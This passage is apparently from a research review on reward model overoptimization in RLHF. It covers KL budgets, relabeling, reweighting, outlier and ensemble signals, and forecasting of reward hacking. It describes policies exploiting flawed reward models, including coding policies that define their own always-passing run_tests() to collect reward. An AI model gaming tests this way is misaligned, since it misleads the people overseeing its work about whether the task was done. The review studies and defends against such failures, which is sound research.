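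Some of the growth may also have causes outside the theorem, because prompt variety and training length increased along with the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues increased $M$ by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest dataset covered 2 prompts and the largest 1,000. They trained for one pass in batches of 600 comparisons, so the proxy with the least data received one update and the one with the most received 500. Gao and colleagues found in their own setup that four passes over the same data did not raise gold reward, while four times as much data did. This is some evidence that longer training was not a cause, but their datasets for this check had at least 2,000 comparisons.

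The experiments test how high gold reward can go, but a KL budget depends on the KL divergence at which it peaks. Aouad and colleagues chose the best n for each proxy but fitted only the gold reward at that point. In the best-of-n formula of Gao and colleagues, the peak gold reward equals β times the KL divergence at the peak, so reward models with different β can reach the same peak reward at different divergences. A reward model with α = 0.6 and β = 0.12 peaks at 0.75 at 6.25 nats, while one with α = 0.85 and β = 0.24 reaches the same peak at 3.1 nats. Fitting the best KL divergence against $\log M$ would test the advice about budgets directly, and their data should already be enough for this.

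Aouad and colleagues did not train a policy. They selected or reweighted responses already sampled from the reference policy, and left policy training and human preferences to future work. Best-of-8,192 corresponds to a KL divergence of about 8 nats, and reweighting 8,192 equally likely responses can reach at most about 9. Reinforcement learning often reaches much larger divergences and can raise the probability of responses that would not appear among 8,192 samples. If gold reward was still rising at the largest n for some proxies, the recorded maximum would understate the true peak.

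### A distant policy that still performed well

Distance from the labeled data does not cause failure by itself, since with a suitable reward model a policy can reach a KL divergence of more than 100 nats without doing badly. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) trained such a reward model in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*. They took an ordinary reward model for Reddit summaries and fine-tuned it to be pessimistic. At each step, it scored 64 responses to a prompt, and training lowered the score of the highest-scoring one relative to a response from the reference policy. A second term in the loss kept the reward model accurate on the human comparisons, so responses could keep a high score only if the comparisons supported it.

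They then used PPO to train policies with 1 billion parameters against both reward models, with and without a KL penalty. Another language model judged how often the resulting summaries beat those written by people. The reference policy's summaries won 25.6% of the time.

| Reward model | KL penalty | KL divergence | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 9.2 | 40.2% |
| Ordinary | No | 192.6 | 7.2% |
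| Pessimistic | Yes | 11.6 | 36.0% |
| Pessimistic | No | 114.0 | 40.8% |

Without a penalty, the policy trained on the ordinary reward model collapsed, but the one trained on the pessimistic model had the highest win rate of the four policies, at a KL divergence of 114. The coverage bound is useless at that distance, since the coverage coefficient must be at least $e^{57}$. Both reward models learned from the same human comparisons, so the difference can't come from the labeled data. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the pessimistic model only against the best of 64 samples, which are about 3 nats from the policy that produced them, yet it remained useful much farther away.

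The comparison is imperfect because the collapsed policy had also moved farther. A curve for each reward model would show whether the ordinary one had already failed by 114 nats. The experiment also used small models and an automated judge. Each row gives only the result at the end of a run, so the pessimistic policy may have been better or worse earlier.

These results are still a good argument for a KL budget when a developer has an ordinary reward model. The KL penalty raised that model's win rate from 7.2% to 40.2%. The pessimistic reward model's policy, which moved far from the starting policy without the penalty, won 40.8%, only 0.6 points more. But adding the penalty lowered the pessimistic model's result by almost 5 points. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that KL penalties can exclude good policies, and a budget based on experience with ordinary reward models would have excluded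 their best policy.

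## Experiments that relabel or reweight the data as the policy moves

Gold reward tends to fall as KL divergence grows, but that doesn't prove that distance from the labeled data causes the fall. Longer training also makes the policy's outputs less varied and may make them harder to compare. Moving the labeled data closer to the policy's current outputs can help separate these causes. If distance is the cause, this should restore the reward model's accuracy and let gold reward rise again. Researchers have tried this by labeling the policy's new outputs. Another method, which needs no new labels, gives more weight to the old comparisons that resemble those outputs.

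### Why more of the same comparisons may not help

Ackermann and colleagues consider a reward model trained on unlimited comparisons of the reference policy's outputs. Let $\theta^\circ$ be the parameters with the lowest average loss on those outputs, and $\theta^*$ the parameters with the lowest average loss on the current policy's outputs. With enough data, training arrives at $\theta^\circ$. Writing $\mathcal{L}_\pi$ for the average loss on the current policy's outputs, the definition of $\theta^*$ gives

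$$\mathcal{L}_\pi(\theta^\circ) \ge \mathcal{L}_\pi(\theta^*).$$

If some setting of the parameters reproduces human judgment exactly, it is best on both the reference policy's outputs and the current policy's. Otherwise, the reward model fits the data at the expense of accuracy on responses that the reference policy rarely writes. Once the current policy writes those responses often, the best settings for the two sets of outputs usually differ, and more comparisons of the reference policy's outputs can't close the gap. The estimate is statistically inconsistent, meaning that it settles on the wrong value however much data it gets. The policy's updates are then wrong too, so even unlimited training may not lead to the best policy.

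In the earlier example, people prefer the answer closer to 300 words, and the only available reward models are "longer" and "shorter". If 99% of the labeled answers have 50 to 250 words and 1% have more than 350, training picks "longer" at any sample size. But "longer" misorders every pair from a policy that writes only answers of more than 350 words.

The argument doesn't show how large the difference is. A reward model with a billion parameters can express far more than two rules, so its errors may come mostly from limited data. The argument also concerns the reward model's loss and doesn't predict where gold reward peaks.

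### Reweighting the old comparisons

Importance weighting is the standard correction. It multiplies the loss on each comparison by

$$w = \frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)\,\pi(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)},$$

which is how much more likely the current policy is than the reference policy to write that pair. The probability of the prompt and the probability of the human choice cancel out, the latter only if human judgment has stayed fixed. The developer can compute $w$ from the two policies without any new labels. In the example, 0.01% of the labeled pairs contain two long answers. In a dataset of 278,496 comparisons, the size that Ackermann and colleagues used, that makes about 28 pairs. Weighting lets those 28 decide, and training switches to "shorter".

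Relying on so few comparisons makes the result noisy. Because $w$ is the product of two ratios, its average square is at least $C^4$, where $C$ is the coverage coefficient. By a common rule of thumb, $n$ weighted comparisons are then worth at most $n/C^4$ unweighted ones. For a best-of-16 policy, the 278,496 comparisons are worth about 4,100. At a KL divergence of 5 nats, they are worth at most 13, and reinforcement learning often reaches much larger divergences.

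Ackermann and colleagues first tested the method on a toy problem where these weights are manageable. The responses were points on a plane with a bumpy reward, and the reward model was a network with only four hidden units, too small to fit the whole surface. As the policy moved, the reward model's accuracy dropped quickly, and the true reward rose and then fell. Retraining with the raw weights made the reward model more accurate near the current policy, and three rounds of retraining brought the policy close to the optimum. This supports the argument well, but the labeled points covered much of the plane, and labeled data can't cover the space of long texts that way.

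They then trained language models to summarize Reddit posts and to answer short chat requests. An 8-billion-parameter gold model labeled the comparisons and judged the results. After every 100,000 training samples, they retrained the reward model with new weights, moved the reference point of the KL penalty to the current policy, and reset the value function, a network that PPO uses to estimate expected reward. The table gives the share of comparisons each policy won against the dataset's responses.

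| Task and model | Before training | Standard training | Reweighted, three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 31.6% | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 28.1% | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 27.5% | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 12.5% | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 39.3% | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The first row averages three random seeds, with standard deviations of 2.7 points for standard training and 1.7 for the new method. The other rows come from single runs. The new method also beat standard training, scoring 70.4% against 57.0%, when GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold model as both annotator and judge, so the method works, at least for summaries.

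### Did the weights cause the gain?

The weights in these language experiments were almost all equal because Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power 0.001 to reduce noise. They also replaced the denominator of the ratio with a mixture of 90% reference policy and 10% current policy. This caps the ratio at 10 before the exponent applies, so no weight can exceed $10^{0.001}\approx 1.002$. A pair that has become 100 nats less likely gets a weight of about 0.90 instead of $e^{-100}$. They describe the exponent as roughly a geometric mean over tokens, but for a pair of 106-token responses, a geometric mean would require an exponent of about 0.005.

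Stronger weighting made no clear difference. In single runs without the mixture, exponents of 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03 gave win rates of 74.3%, 70.0%, 74.3% and 72.2%, compared with 64.4% for standard training. At 0.03, a log ratio of 100 nats changes a weight 20-fold. The experiments lack a control with an exponent of 0, which would retrain the reward model on the same data with equal weights. Retraining alone might help, because the new model may not repeat all the mistakes the policy learned to exploit in the old one. Bai and colleagues saw something similar with their separate preference models, though they trained those on different halves of the data.

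An ablation, which tests parts of the method separately, suggests that most of the gain comes from moving the KL reference point rather than from changing the reward model. In a single run of each variant, standard training won 59.6% of comparisons and the full method won 71.7%. Moving the reference point while keeping the original reward model raised the win rate to 67.5%, which accounts for about two thirds of the gain. The remaining 4 points aren't much larger than the variation between seeds in the main experiment.

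Moving the reference point leaves the labels where they are and lets the policy move farther from them, so if distance were the main cause of failure, this step should have done harm. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) studied it on its own in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. With the same summaries, the same 1-billion-parameter model and an unchanged reward model, regular resets of the reference point raised the win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%. Resets also helped two of the three other models they tested on summaries and made almost no difference for the third.

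Resets may work partly by weakening the penalty, but the path that training takes must matter too. In theory, the best policy after $i$ rounds is the same as the best policy from one run with the penalty divided by $i$, yet no fixed penalty tested matched the resets. Measured against the gold model's labels, the reward model's loss on the policy's outputs fell in the later part of each round, so the reward model became more accurate on those outputs without training on any new labels.

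Ackermann and colleagues explain this result by arguing that longer training within a round moves the policy to a flatter maximum, where small changes barely affect the score. If human judgment changes gradually between similar responses, a sharp peak in the reward model's score is probably an error, and a policy at a flat maximum avoids such peaks. Their proof assumes continuous actions instead of text, and they concede that a flat maximum can also be wrong. They also report that with a strong penalty on sharpness, a weak reward model could be more accurate on the policy's outputs than on its own training distribution, which no one would predict from distance alone.

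### Four rounds of new labels

Reweighting can only use what the old comparisons contain, so collecting new labels is a better test. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi ran four rounds of relabeling. In each round, they generated two answers to each of 1,000 instructions with the latest policy and used a 7-billion-parameter gold model to label the better one. They trained a new 70-million-parameter reward model on these labels, then trained a 410-million-parameter policy against it for 6,000 steps with a very weak KL penalty. They repeated nearly every variant with eight random seeds.

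The experiment compared three ways of choosing the training data: only the newest round, all rounds pooled, or a sample from all rounds with the size held constant. The policy restarted from the reference policy each round. In the first round, gold reward fell below zero beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats. In the fourth round, it stayed positive at those distances with all three methods. With only the newest data, the fourth reward model trained on no more comparisons than the first, so the improvement can't be due to a larger dataset. This is good evidence that it matters which outputs are labeled.

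Pooling the labels from all rounds worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. Even a sample from all rounds that was no larger than the newest batch did slightly better than the newest labels alone. A policy that restarts from the reference policy first produces outputs like those from earlier rounds, so the reward model probably needs both old and new labels. Pooling also gives the reward model four times as much data by the last round, and Wolf and colleagues did not test that many comparisons from the reference policy alone. Averaging the scores or weights of reward models from different rounds did not match pooling when the models were small. With 160 million parameters, averaging the scores came close.

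Most variants gained little after the third round, and all of them still overoptimized slightly after the fourth. Distance could still be the cause, because the labels in each round cover the previous policy's responses, while the new policy optimizes a different reward model and may find responses that no earlier policy wrote. Wolf and colleagues connect this to a theorem about models that change the data they are later tested on. Under the theorem, repeated retraining converges quickly to a stable model if, among other conditions, a small change in the model causes only a small change in the data. Reinforcement learning generally violates that condition, because a slightly different reward model can produce a very different policy.

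New labels also came too late for some policies. When each round continued from the previous policy instead of restarting, the policy overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to lost variety in the policy's outputs. A developer who waits for clear signs of failure before relabeling may therefore also need to go back to an earlier checkpoint.

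They measured the mismatch between the proxy and gold rewards with maximum mean discrepancy, the kernel distance described earlier, applied to scores rather than texts. They scored the same policy outputs with both models, rescaled each set of scores to mean 0 and variance 1, and computed the distance between the two distributions. The distance was lowest when the policy's outputs resembled the data from that round, and it then rose at high KL divergence, most steeply in the first round. This pattern fits the distance explanation, but the measure can't be used as a forecast because it requires gold scores for the current policy. It can also miss severe failures. If the gold scores are symmetric around their mean, a proxy that reverses every ranking can have exactly the same distribution of rescaled scores, which makes the discrepancy zero.

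These models were very small, and Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. The first round may therefore have failed partly because its reward model was poor everywhere.

### Rounds of human labels

Experiments with human relabeling came before these simulations. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai and colleagues suspected that their reward models became unreliable at high scores because few labeled responses scored that high. They had crowdworkers compare responses from their best policies, added these comparisons to the old ones, and trained new reward models and policies. Trained policies write less varied text, so the team collected responses from several policy snapshots at once.

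They also ran a controlled test with 52-billion-parameter models. One policy's reward model learned from about 44,000 comparisons of early models' responses. The other's learned from a dataset of the same size, split evenly between early responses, responses chosen by best-of-n sampling, and responses from trained policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy whose reward model learned from the mixture. Each policy's training prompts came partly from its reward model's dataset, so the prompts differed too. Still, the result shows that moving some labels to responses from best-of-n sampling and trained policies helps even when the number of labels stays the same.

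Even after training on all three kinds of data, the reward model ranked 74% of held-out pairs correctly for early responses, 70% for best-of-n responses and 67% for responses from trained policies. Bai and colleagues say the accuracy fell because good responses are harder to tell apart.

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on an open model family, describes the same difficulty on a larger scale. Meta collected over a million comparisons in 14 weekly batches, using better models to write the responses as the project went on. The share of pairs that annotators rated as nearly equal rose sharply over that time. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which covers the next generation, describes six rounds, each with new comparisons. Meta trained its reward models on all the comparisons collected so far, much like the pooling that worked best for Wolf and colleagues, but used only the latest batches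 for direct preference optimization.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on chatbots improved in rounds while in public use, tested reward models on batches collected after their training data. The models ranked about 55–60% of pairs correctly in fixed conversations and 50–55% in interactive ones, where 50% is chance. Accuracy on a batch rose once that batch joined the training data. Near-ties alone therefore can't explain the initial low accuracy, because a reward model can't learn much from nearly random labels. But the new batches may also have differed in their users, topics or standards of judgment, so the low accuracy can't be attributed to the policy's movement alone.

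### Labels after every batch

In all of these rounds, the policy moves away from the labels again before the next collection. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, almost eliminated the delay between collections. They trained a 9-billion-parameter policy and simulated human choices with a much larger reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro. The offline version labeled only the starting policy's responses. A periodic version collected new labels after every 25,600 choices and retrained from scratch. The online version labeled the current policy's responses to 64 prompts, updated both the reward model and the policy, and repeated this with the next 64 prompts.

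Both ways of refreshing the labels did much better than the offline version. The best variant needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match the offline version with 200,000. This tenfold reduction overstates the effect of fresh labels alone, because some of it comes from choosing the pairs that the reward model was most uncertain about and some from changes to how the policy learns.

Online training still collapsed after a while unless Asghari and colleagues changed the policy update. For each pair of responses, the usual update weights each response by its predicted chance of winning minus one half, which pushes the policy toward the likely winner and away from the likely loser with equal strength. They added a small positive constant to both weights, making the push toward the winner slightly stronger, and the policy then kept improving at the full learning rate. The reward model might have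 lagged a little behind the policy, since it received only one small update per batch. But adding the constant prevented the collapse without changing the labels, which suggests that old labels were not the main cause.

### How much of the failure comes from distance

Distance causes some of the failure. The strongest evidence comes from Bai and colleagues and from Wolf and colleagues, who each compared equal amounts of data and got better results by changing which policies the labeled responses came from. The reweighting experiments add little evidence, because their weights barely differed and most of the gain in the ablation came from a change that let the policy move farther away.

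The share is harder to estimate. The reward model of Stiennon and colleagues lost about 7 points of accuracy on a trained policy's summaries. The reward model in the experiment by Bai and colleagues lost as much on trained policies' responses, even though it had trained on such responses. These are separate studies with different tasks and annotators, which limits the comparison. Still, a drop of about 7 points can evidently occur even with fresh labels, so a developer who sees one can't assume that relabeling would reverse it.

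Estimating directly how much accuracy is lost to old labels would require testing two reward models on the same pairs from one policy, one trained only on the old comparisons and the other on the same number of comparisons, including some of the policy's own outputs. Suppose the old model ranks 74% of its own held-out pairs correctly but only 60% of the policy's pairs, and the relabeled model ranks 67% of the policy's pairs correctly. Old labels would then account for 7 of the 14 lost points, and harder comparisons or the reward model's limits would account for the rest. None of these studies reports both models' accuracy on the policy's pairs, though Wolf and colleagues could compute it from their simulated labels without paying for annotation. Repeating the measurement at several checkpoints would show whether the loss recovered by relabeling, which is the part a distance measure might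 predict, grows with distance.

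## Signals read during training

Relabeling shows how a reward model failed only after someone has judged the new outputs. During a run, a developer needs a measure that takes little compute at every checkpoint and changes before gold reward falls. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), rates the many proposed measures by the access and compute they require. KL divergence takes little compute and needs only output probabilities, but it doesn't distinguish between kinds of change to the policy. A stress test edits the policy's outputs and checks whether the reward model's scores change more when the formatting is altered than when the meaning is damaged. It needs no access to the model's internals, but it requires extra scoring. A drop in the size of the activations in the policy's final layer takes little compute to measure, and the survey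 treats it as a sign that the policy's outputs have begun to depend less on the prompt.

The table compares how early four approaches give a warning, which the survey doesn't do for its signals. Researchers have tested these four approaches in more detail.

| Signal | What the developer needs | What researchers checked it against | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of outliers in a reward model's features | A special reward model and responses from the reference policy | Failures and win rates judged by GPT-4 | During the run, lead time unknown |
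| Disagreement among reward models | Several reward models, ideally pretrained separately | A larger reward model | During the run, lead time unknown |
| Calibration on the policy's outputs | A judge that gives probabilities, and some true labels | Answer keys for math problems | Same step, so not a forecast |
| Simulated training | Earlier runs and a detector of exploits | The step at which half of outputs exploit a loophole | Before the run |

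### Counting outliers in a reward model's features

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, propose the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP), the share of the policy's responses that look abnormal when compared with the reference policy's responses in a reward model's internal features. The MOP replaces the Cluster Separation Index, an earlier outlier measure from *InfoRM* (2024).

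1. Train a reward model with an information bottleneck, a narrow layer of 128 or 256 numbers between the language model and the final score. For each response, the network outputs a normal distribution over these numbers, draws a sample $s$ from it, and computes the score from $s$. The training loss for a pair is the usual Bradley-Terry loss plus

$$\beta\sum_{y}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(s\mid x,y)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big),$$

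where the sum covers both responses. Any information about a response that passes through the layer increases this term, so training favors features that help predict the preference labels.

2. Pass the reference policy's responses through this layer and fit a Gaussian to the results, with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. Miao and colleagues discard extreme responses first to make the fit better.

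3. Compute the squared Mahalanobis distance of each response from the current policy,

$$D^2=(s-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(s-\mu).$$

A deviation counts for more in a direction where the reference policy's responses vary little.

4. Calculate how often a response from the fitted Gaussian would be at least this far away. Under that Gaussian, $D^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as the layer has numbers. A response with a p-value below 0.01 counts as an outlier, and the MOP is the share of outliers.

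An unchanged policy should have an MOP of about 1%. With 128 features, a typical response has a distance of about 11.3, and the test flags any response beyond about 13.0.

A few extreme responses can raise the MOP much more than a moderate shift in all of them. If every response shifts by 2 standard deviations in the same direction, the best possible discriminator is right 84% of the time, but the MOP only rises from 1% to 2%. At 4 standard deviations, the size of the shift in the earlier normal example, the discriminator is right 97.7% of the time and the MOP is 9%. The MOP is also about 9% if 8% of responses are extreme outliers and the rest haven't changed, but the discriminator is then right only 54% of the time. The MOP is therefore less likely to trigger an alarm over a small change of style. Like other distances, though, it doesn't show whether the responses have improved or worsened.

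### Tests on four language models

Miao and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B on prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness, then tested the policies on prompts from 15 datasets. For every model and dataset, the responses that GPT-4 labeled as failures were much farther from the reference policy's responses than the others were. This evidence is narrower than 60 combinations of model and dataset would suggest, because the datasets only supplied test prompts for the same few policies. When the policies trained against an ordinary reward model, the Mahalanobis outlier probability (MOP) stayed low at first and later rose sharply. The MOP curves cover all 15 datasets for Llama 2 and three for the other models.

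The method depends on the bottleneck. In an ordinary reward model's features, outliers did not reliably match the failures that GPT-4 had labeled. A developer therefore has to train a bottleneck reward model to compute the MOP, although the policy can train against an ordinary one. Even in the bottleneck features, Euclidean and cosine distance did not separate failures from normal responses in a test on Llama 2.

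The Gaussian also describes the reference policy's outputs, so the MOP, like KL divergence, measures distance from the reference policy rather than from the labeled data. The reference policy's outputs may not resemble that data. In these experiments, the reward models were trained on Anthropic's comparisons, while the reference policies were fine-tuned on a collection of ChatGPT conversations.

### What GPT-4 counts as a failure

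GPT-4's instructions list three kinds of failure: severe repetition, needless refusal on safety grounds, and straying far from the question. A fluent answer that flatters the user or cites invented sources fits none of these categories. GPT-4 also judged the win rates, so both kinds of evidence can miss the same failures. Repetitive or irrelevant text is unusual by almost any measure, so a method that detects it may still miss subtler failures.

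The bottleneck might even make subtle failures harder to detect. In the earlier example, invented citations were rare in the labeled pairs, so the training loss would favor discarding the information that separates them from real ones. A policy that invents citations in every answer could then have a normal MOP.

### Does the signal come before the failure?

Miao and colleagues report that the sharp rise in the MOP "coincides with the emergence of outliers", which is true by definition because the MOP counts outliers. They plotted both the MOP and GPT-4 win rates over training for the same language models, but they don't report any lead time between the rise in the MOP and the policy getting worse.

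A developer can't predict the first bad responses by counting them, but the count could still rise before average quality falls. The share of bad responses at which quality starts to fall varies. Gold reward peaks when about 40% of outputs are overrated in the example with padded answers, but at only about 12% in the example with rare large errors. So even a developer who could count the bad responses perfectly would not know at what share to stop training.

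The most practical evidence comes from an early-stopping test in which Miao and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B against an ordinary reward model and used the MOP to decide when to stop. GPT-4 judged the resulting policy better than both a policy trained to the end and one trained with a KL penalty. This held on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, and on Anthropic Helpful.

Both datasets mainly test helpfulness, but the KL penalty was most useful for harmlessness. In separate comparisons on Anthropic Harmless, a policy trained on the bottleneck reward model won 63.6% of the time against the ordinary policy and lost 7.6%, with the rest ties. When the ordinary policy had a KL penalty, the bottleneck policy won 34.9% and lost 28.4%. On Anthropic Helpful, the penalty made the ordinary policy do slightly worse against the bottleneck policy. The early-stopping test therefore left out harmlessness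 prompts, where the penalty would have been hardest to beat. It also did not compare the MOP with stopping at a fixed step or a fixed KL divergence, so it does not show whether the MOP improves on rules that need less computation.

Miao and colleagues also subtract the Mahalanobis distance from the reward during training. This helped on Anthropic Harmless, where GPT-4 preferred the penalized Llama 2 policy 39.2% of the time and the unpenalized one 16.3%. But the penalty also makes a low MOP weaker evidence that nothing is wrong. Wang and colleagues warn that this can happen with any signal developers use to steer training.

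### Disagreement among reward models

Several reward models trained on the same comparisons will give similar scores where the data settle the matter, but may differ elsewhere. Their disagreement can therefore serve as an estimate of error on new outputs. Suppose reward model $i$ gives a response the score

$$R_i = r^* + b + e_i,$$

where $r^*$ is the gold reward, $b$ is an error that all the models share, and $e_i$ is the model's own error. The variance of the scores shows how large the individual errors are. The shared error adds the same amount to every score, so it has no effect on the variance.

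For example, suppose two responses both have a gold reward of 0. Five models score the first at 3, 1, 0.5, −1 and −1, for a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 2.2. They score the second at 2.2, 2.1, 2.0, 1.9 and 1.8, for a mean of 2.0 and a variance of 0.02. The models agree more closely on the second response, although the error in their mean score is four times as large.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used the variance as a penalty on the reward:

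$$R = \frac1k\sum_i R_i-\lambda\,\frac1k\sum_i\Big(R_i-\frac1k\sum_j R_j\Big)^2.$$

With λ = 0.5, the first response's score drops from 0.5 to −0.6, while the second response still scores 1.99. The experiments also tested using the lowest of the five scores. Each ensemble had five reward models trained on the same data with different random seeds, and a 7-billion-parameter model supplied the gold reward. Some runs reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among people.

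In best-of-n sampling with noisy labels, optimizing the plain average of 44-million-parameter reward models eventually made gold reward fall. Optimizing the average with a variance penalty, or the lowest score, did not, even at n = 12,500. The reward models were the same in each case, so their disagreement must contain information about their errors that the average lacks. With PPO, both methods reduced overoptimization, and adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it while barely reducing gold reward. With noisy labels, a single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which lowered the final gold reward considerably.

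These results show that disagreement is useful for changing the reward, but they don't show how well it would predict the peak. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tracked disagreement during training. They pretrained five versions of the T5 language model from scratch at each of three sizes, using different random seeds, and fine-tuned each version five times per task. On held-out labeled data, the 25 reward models of each size had almost the same accuracy. For Reddit summaries, the largest models averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

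They then trained policies to write summaries and, every 2,000 steps, had pairs of reward models rank five summaries of each post. The models' rankings agreed less as training went on, especially when the KL penalty was weak. Reward models that agree on labeled data can therefore start to disagree as the policy changes, and a developer can observe this without new labels.

Agreement between reward models can also fall without their errors growing. Suppose the gold rewards of the responses to a prompt have a standard deviation of 1 and each reward model adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The correlation between two models' scores is then 0.8. If the policy's responses become more alike and the standard deviation of their gold rewards drops to 0.5, the correlation falls to 0.5, although the errors are no larger than before. The variance of the scores across models avoids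 this problem, but it also includes any constant difference between two models' scores for a prompt, which doesn't affect how the models rank the responses. Eisenstein and colleagues add a small term to the training loss to keep the models' scores centered near zero.

### Errors that every reward model shares

Reward models built from the same pretrained model share more errors than reward models built from different ones. When one reward model picked the best of n responses, others with the same pretraining also overrated that response, while those with different pretraining scored it clearly lower. Two models with different pretraining disagreed about the best of 16 responses more than half the time. Eisenstein and colleagues note that the two reward models Bai and colleagues trained on separate halves of their data shared their pretraining, so the gap between their scores may understate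 their errors.

Reward models that were pretrained separately still shared some errors. Summaries became too short when the reward was for factual accuracy and too wordy when it was for quality, and assistants overused formulaic layouts. In one example, every reward model gave a good score to a wordy reply that did not answer the question. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that an ensemble with a shared bias leads to the policy that is best under the biased average, so adding more members with the same bias would not remove the bias.

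Pretraining each ensemble member separately takes a lot of compute, and the methods that take less produce less varied members. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) puts three scoring heads on one reward model and reports about the same gold reward as with three complete reward models. Monitoring disagreement between the heads takes little compute, but they share all their features, so their scores can't differ over anything those features miss. Critics trained to disagree have the same limit when they reuse the reward model's features, though their training searches for the largest disagreement, while an ensemble only samples from the possible ones.

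### A reward that stayed accurate while the policy changed

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) measured the overestimation gap directly on a policy's outputs as they changed during training. The reward comes from a judge with about 26 billion parameters that estimates the probability that a math answer is correct, without seeing the answer key. Agnihotri and Kapoor adjusted these probabilities using 1,024 labeled answers from four other language models, then kept the judge fixed while a 1.7-billion-parameter policy trained against it.

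The policy trained for 100 steps and produced 25,600 answers. An answer key, which had no influence on training, showed how many were correct. The reward model slightly underrated the policy throughout the run. The average reward was 0.04 to 0.06 below the true share of correct answers, and the gap did not grow. Accuracy on a held-out test rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, compared with 76.9% for a policy trained on the answer key.

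The policy's average answer on the test grew from 837 to 1,056 tokens, a change that a classifier two-sample test could probably detect. The policy trained on the answer key wrote answers of similar length, so the extra length probably didn't come from exploiting the judge. A policy's outputs can therefore change without the reward failing, and an alarm triggered by any detectable change would have stopped a run that was going well.

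The same judge did worse on harder problems. Agnihotri and Kapoor trained another policy only on problems that the starting model usually failed. The judge gave this policy's answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, but only 17% were. The researchers attribute this gap of 0.11 to having calibrated the judge on problems of mixed difficulty. KL divergence would not have detected this shift in the prompts. The policy still improved despite the gap, with test accuracy rising to 74.1%, and the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted stayed at 9–10%.

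The main run was done only once, for 100 steps, with a small policy and a much larger judge, so a longer run might still produce answers that the judge overrates. Math is also unusual in having answer keys. Elsewhere, a developer would need people to label some of the policy's answers, though a small number can be enough. In the main run, the mean squared difference between reward and correctness was 0.077, so 100 labels would estimate the average gap between them with a standard error of about 0.03. That is precise enough to notice a gap of 0.1, but only after it has appeared.

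### A forecast made before training

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) forecast failure without using any distance. They study models trained to write code, with rewards for passing automatic tests. In their main setting, the prompt states that `run_tests()` will check the solution but leaves that function undefined, so a model can write its own version that accepts anything and still earn the full reward. The paper defines the onset of failure as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled solutions exploit this loophole.

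How often a model exploits the loophole before training does not determine when the onset occurs. Some models with a higher initial rate took much longer to reach it. For the same starting model, the timing also depended on the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of solutions sampled per problem, so Deng and colleagues simulate the whole run.

The simulator starts from estimates of how often the untrained model solves each problem, exploits the loophole or does neither. At each simulated step, it randomly draws outcomes for the scheduled problems and updates the probabilities for all problems. Parameters learned from real runs determine how much a rewarded exploit on one problem raises the probability of exploits on the others. Repeating the simulation 100 times gives a range for when exploitation is likely to begin.

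Deng and colleagues collected 325 runs but used only some of them in the main test. They fitted the simulator to 10 runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then used it to forecast eight new training setups for a 4-billion-parameter model. They had run each setup 10 times and, for comparison, used five of its real runs to predict the other five.

| Forecast | Average error in the median onset | Rank correlation across setups |
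|---|---|---|
| Simulator | 11.3% | 0.85 |
| Five real runs | 23.5% | 0.67 |

Real runs vary a lot between random seeds, which is probably why five of them predict so poorly. In one of the eight setups, both forecasts had zero error, most likely because none of its runs reached the onset. Without that setup, the simulator's average error is still lower, at 12.9% versus 26.9%. The simulator also helped choose four problem orders that delayed the onset by 96.6% on average, compared with four standard orders. The 10 small runs took about 133 GPU-hours and one run of the larger model took about 49, so the method saves compute after roughly three setups.

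These forecasts concern flawed automatic tests rather than a learned reward model, so there are no human comparisons and no labeled distribution for the policy to move away from. The method also needs earlier runs on the same set of problems and a reliable detector of exploits. For code, Deng and colleagues could build this detector by checking each solution against a hidden set of correct tests. For a learned reward model, the detector would have to recognize responses that the model scores too highly, which requires gold scores for at least the earlier runs.

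An onset at half of all outputs may also come too late for a developer who wants the best checkpoint, as it would in the example with padded answers. The definition allows a lower threshold, but Deng and colleagues used one half throughout.
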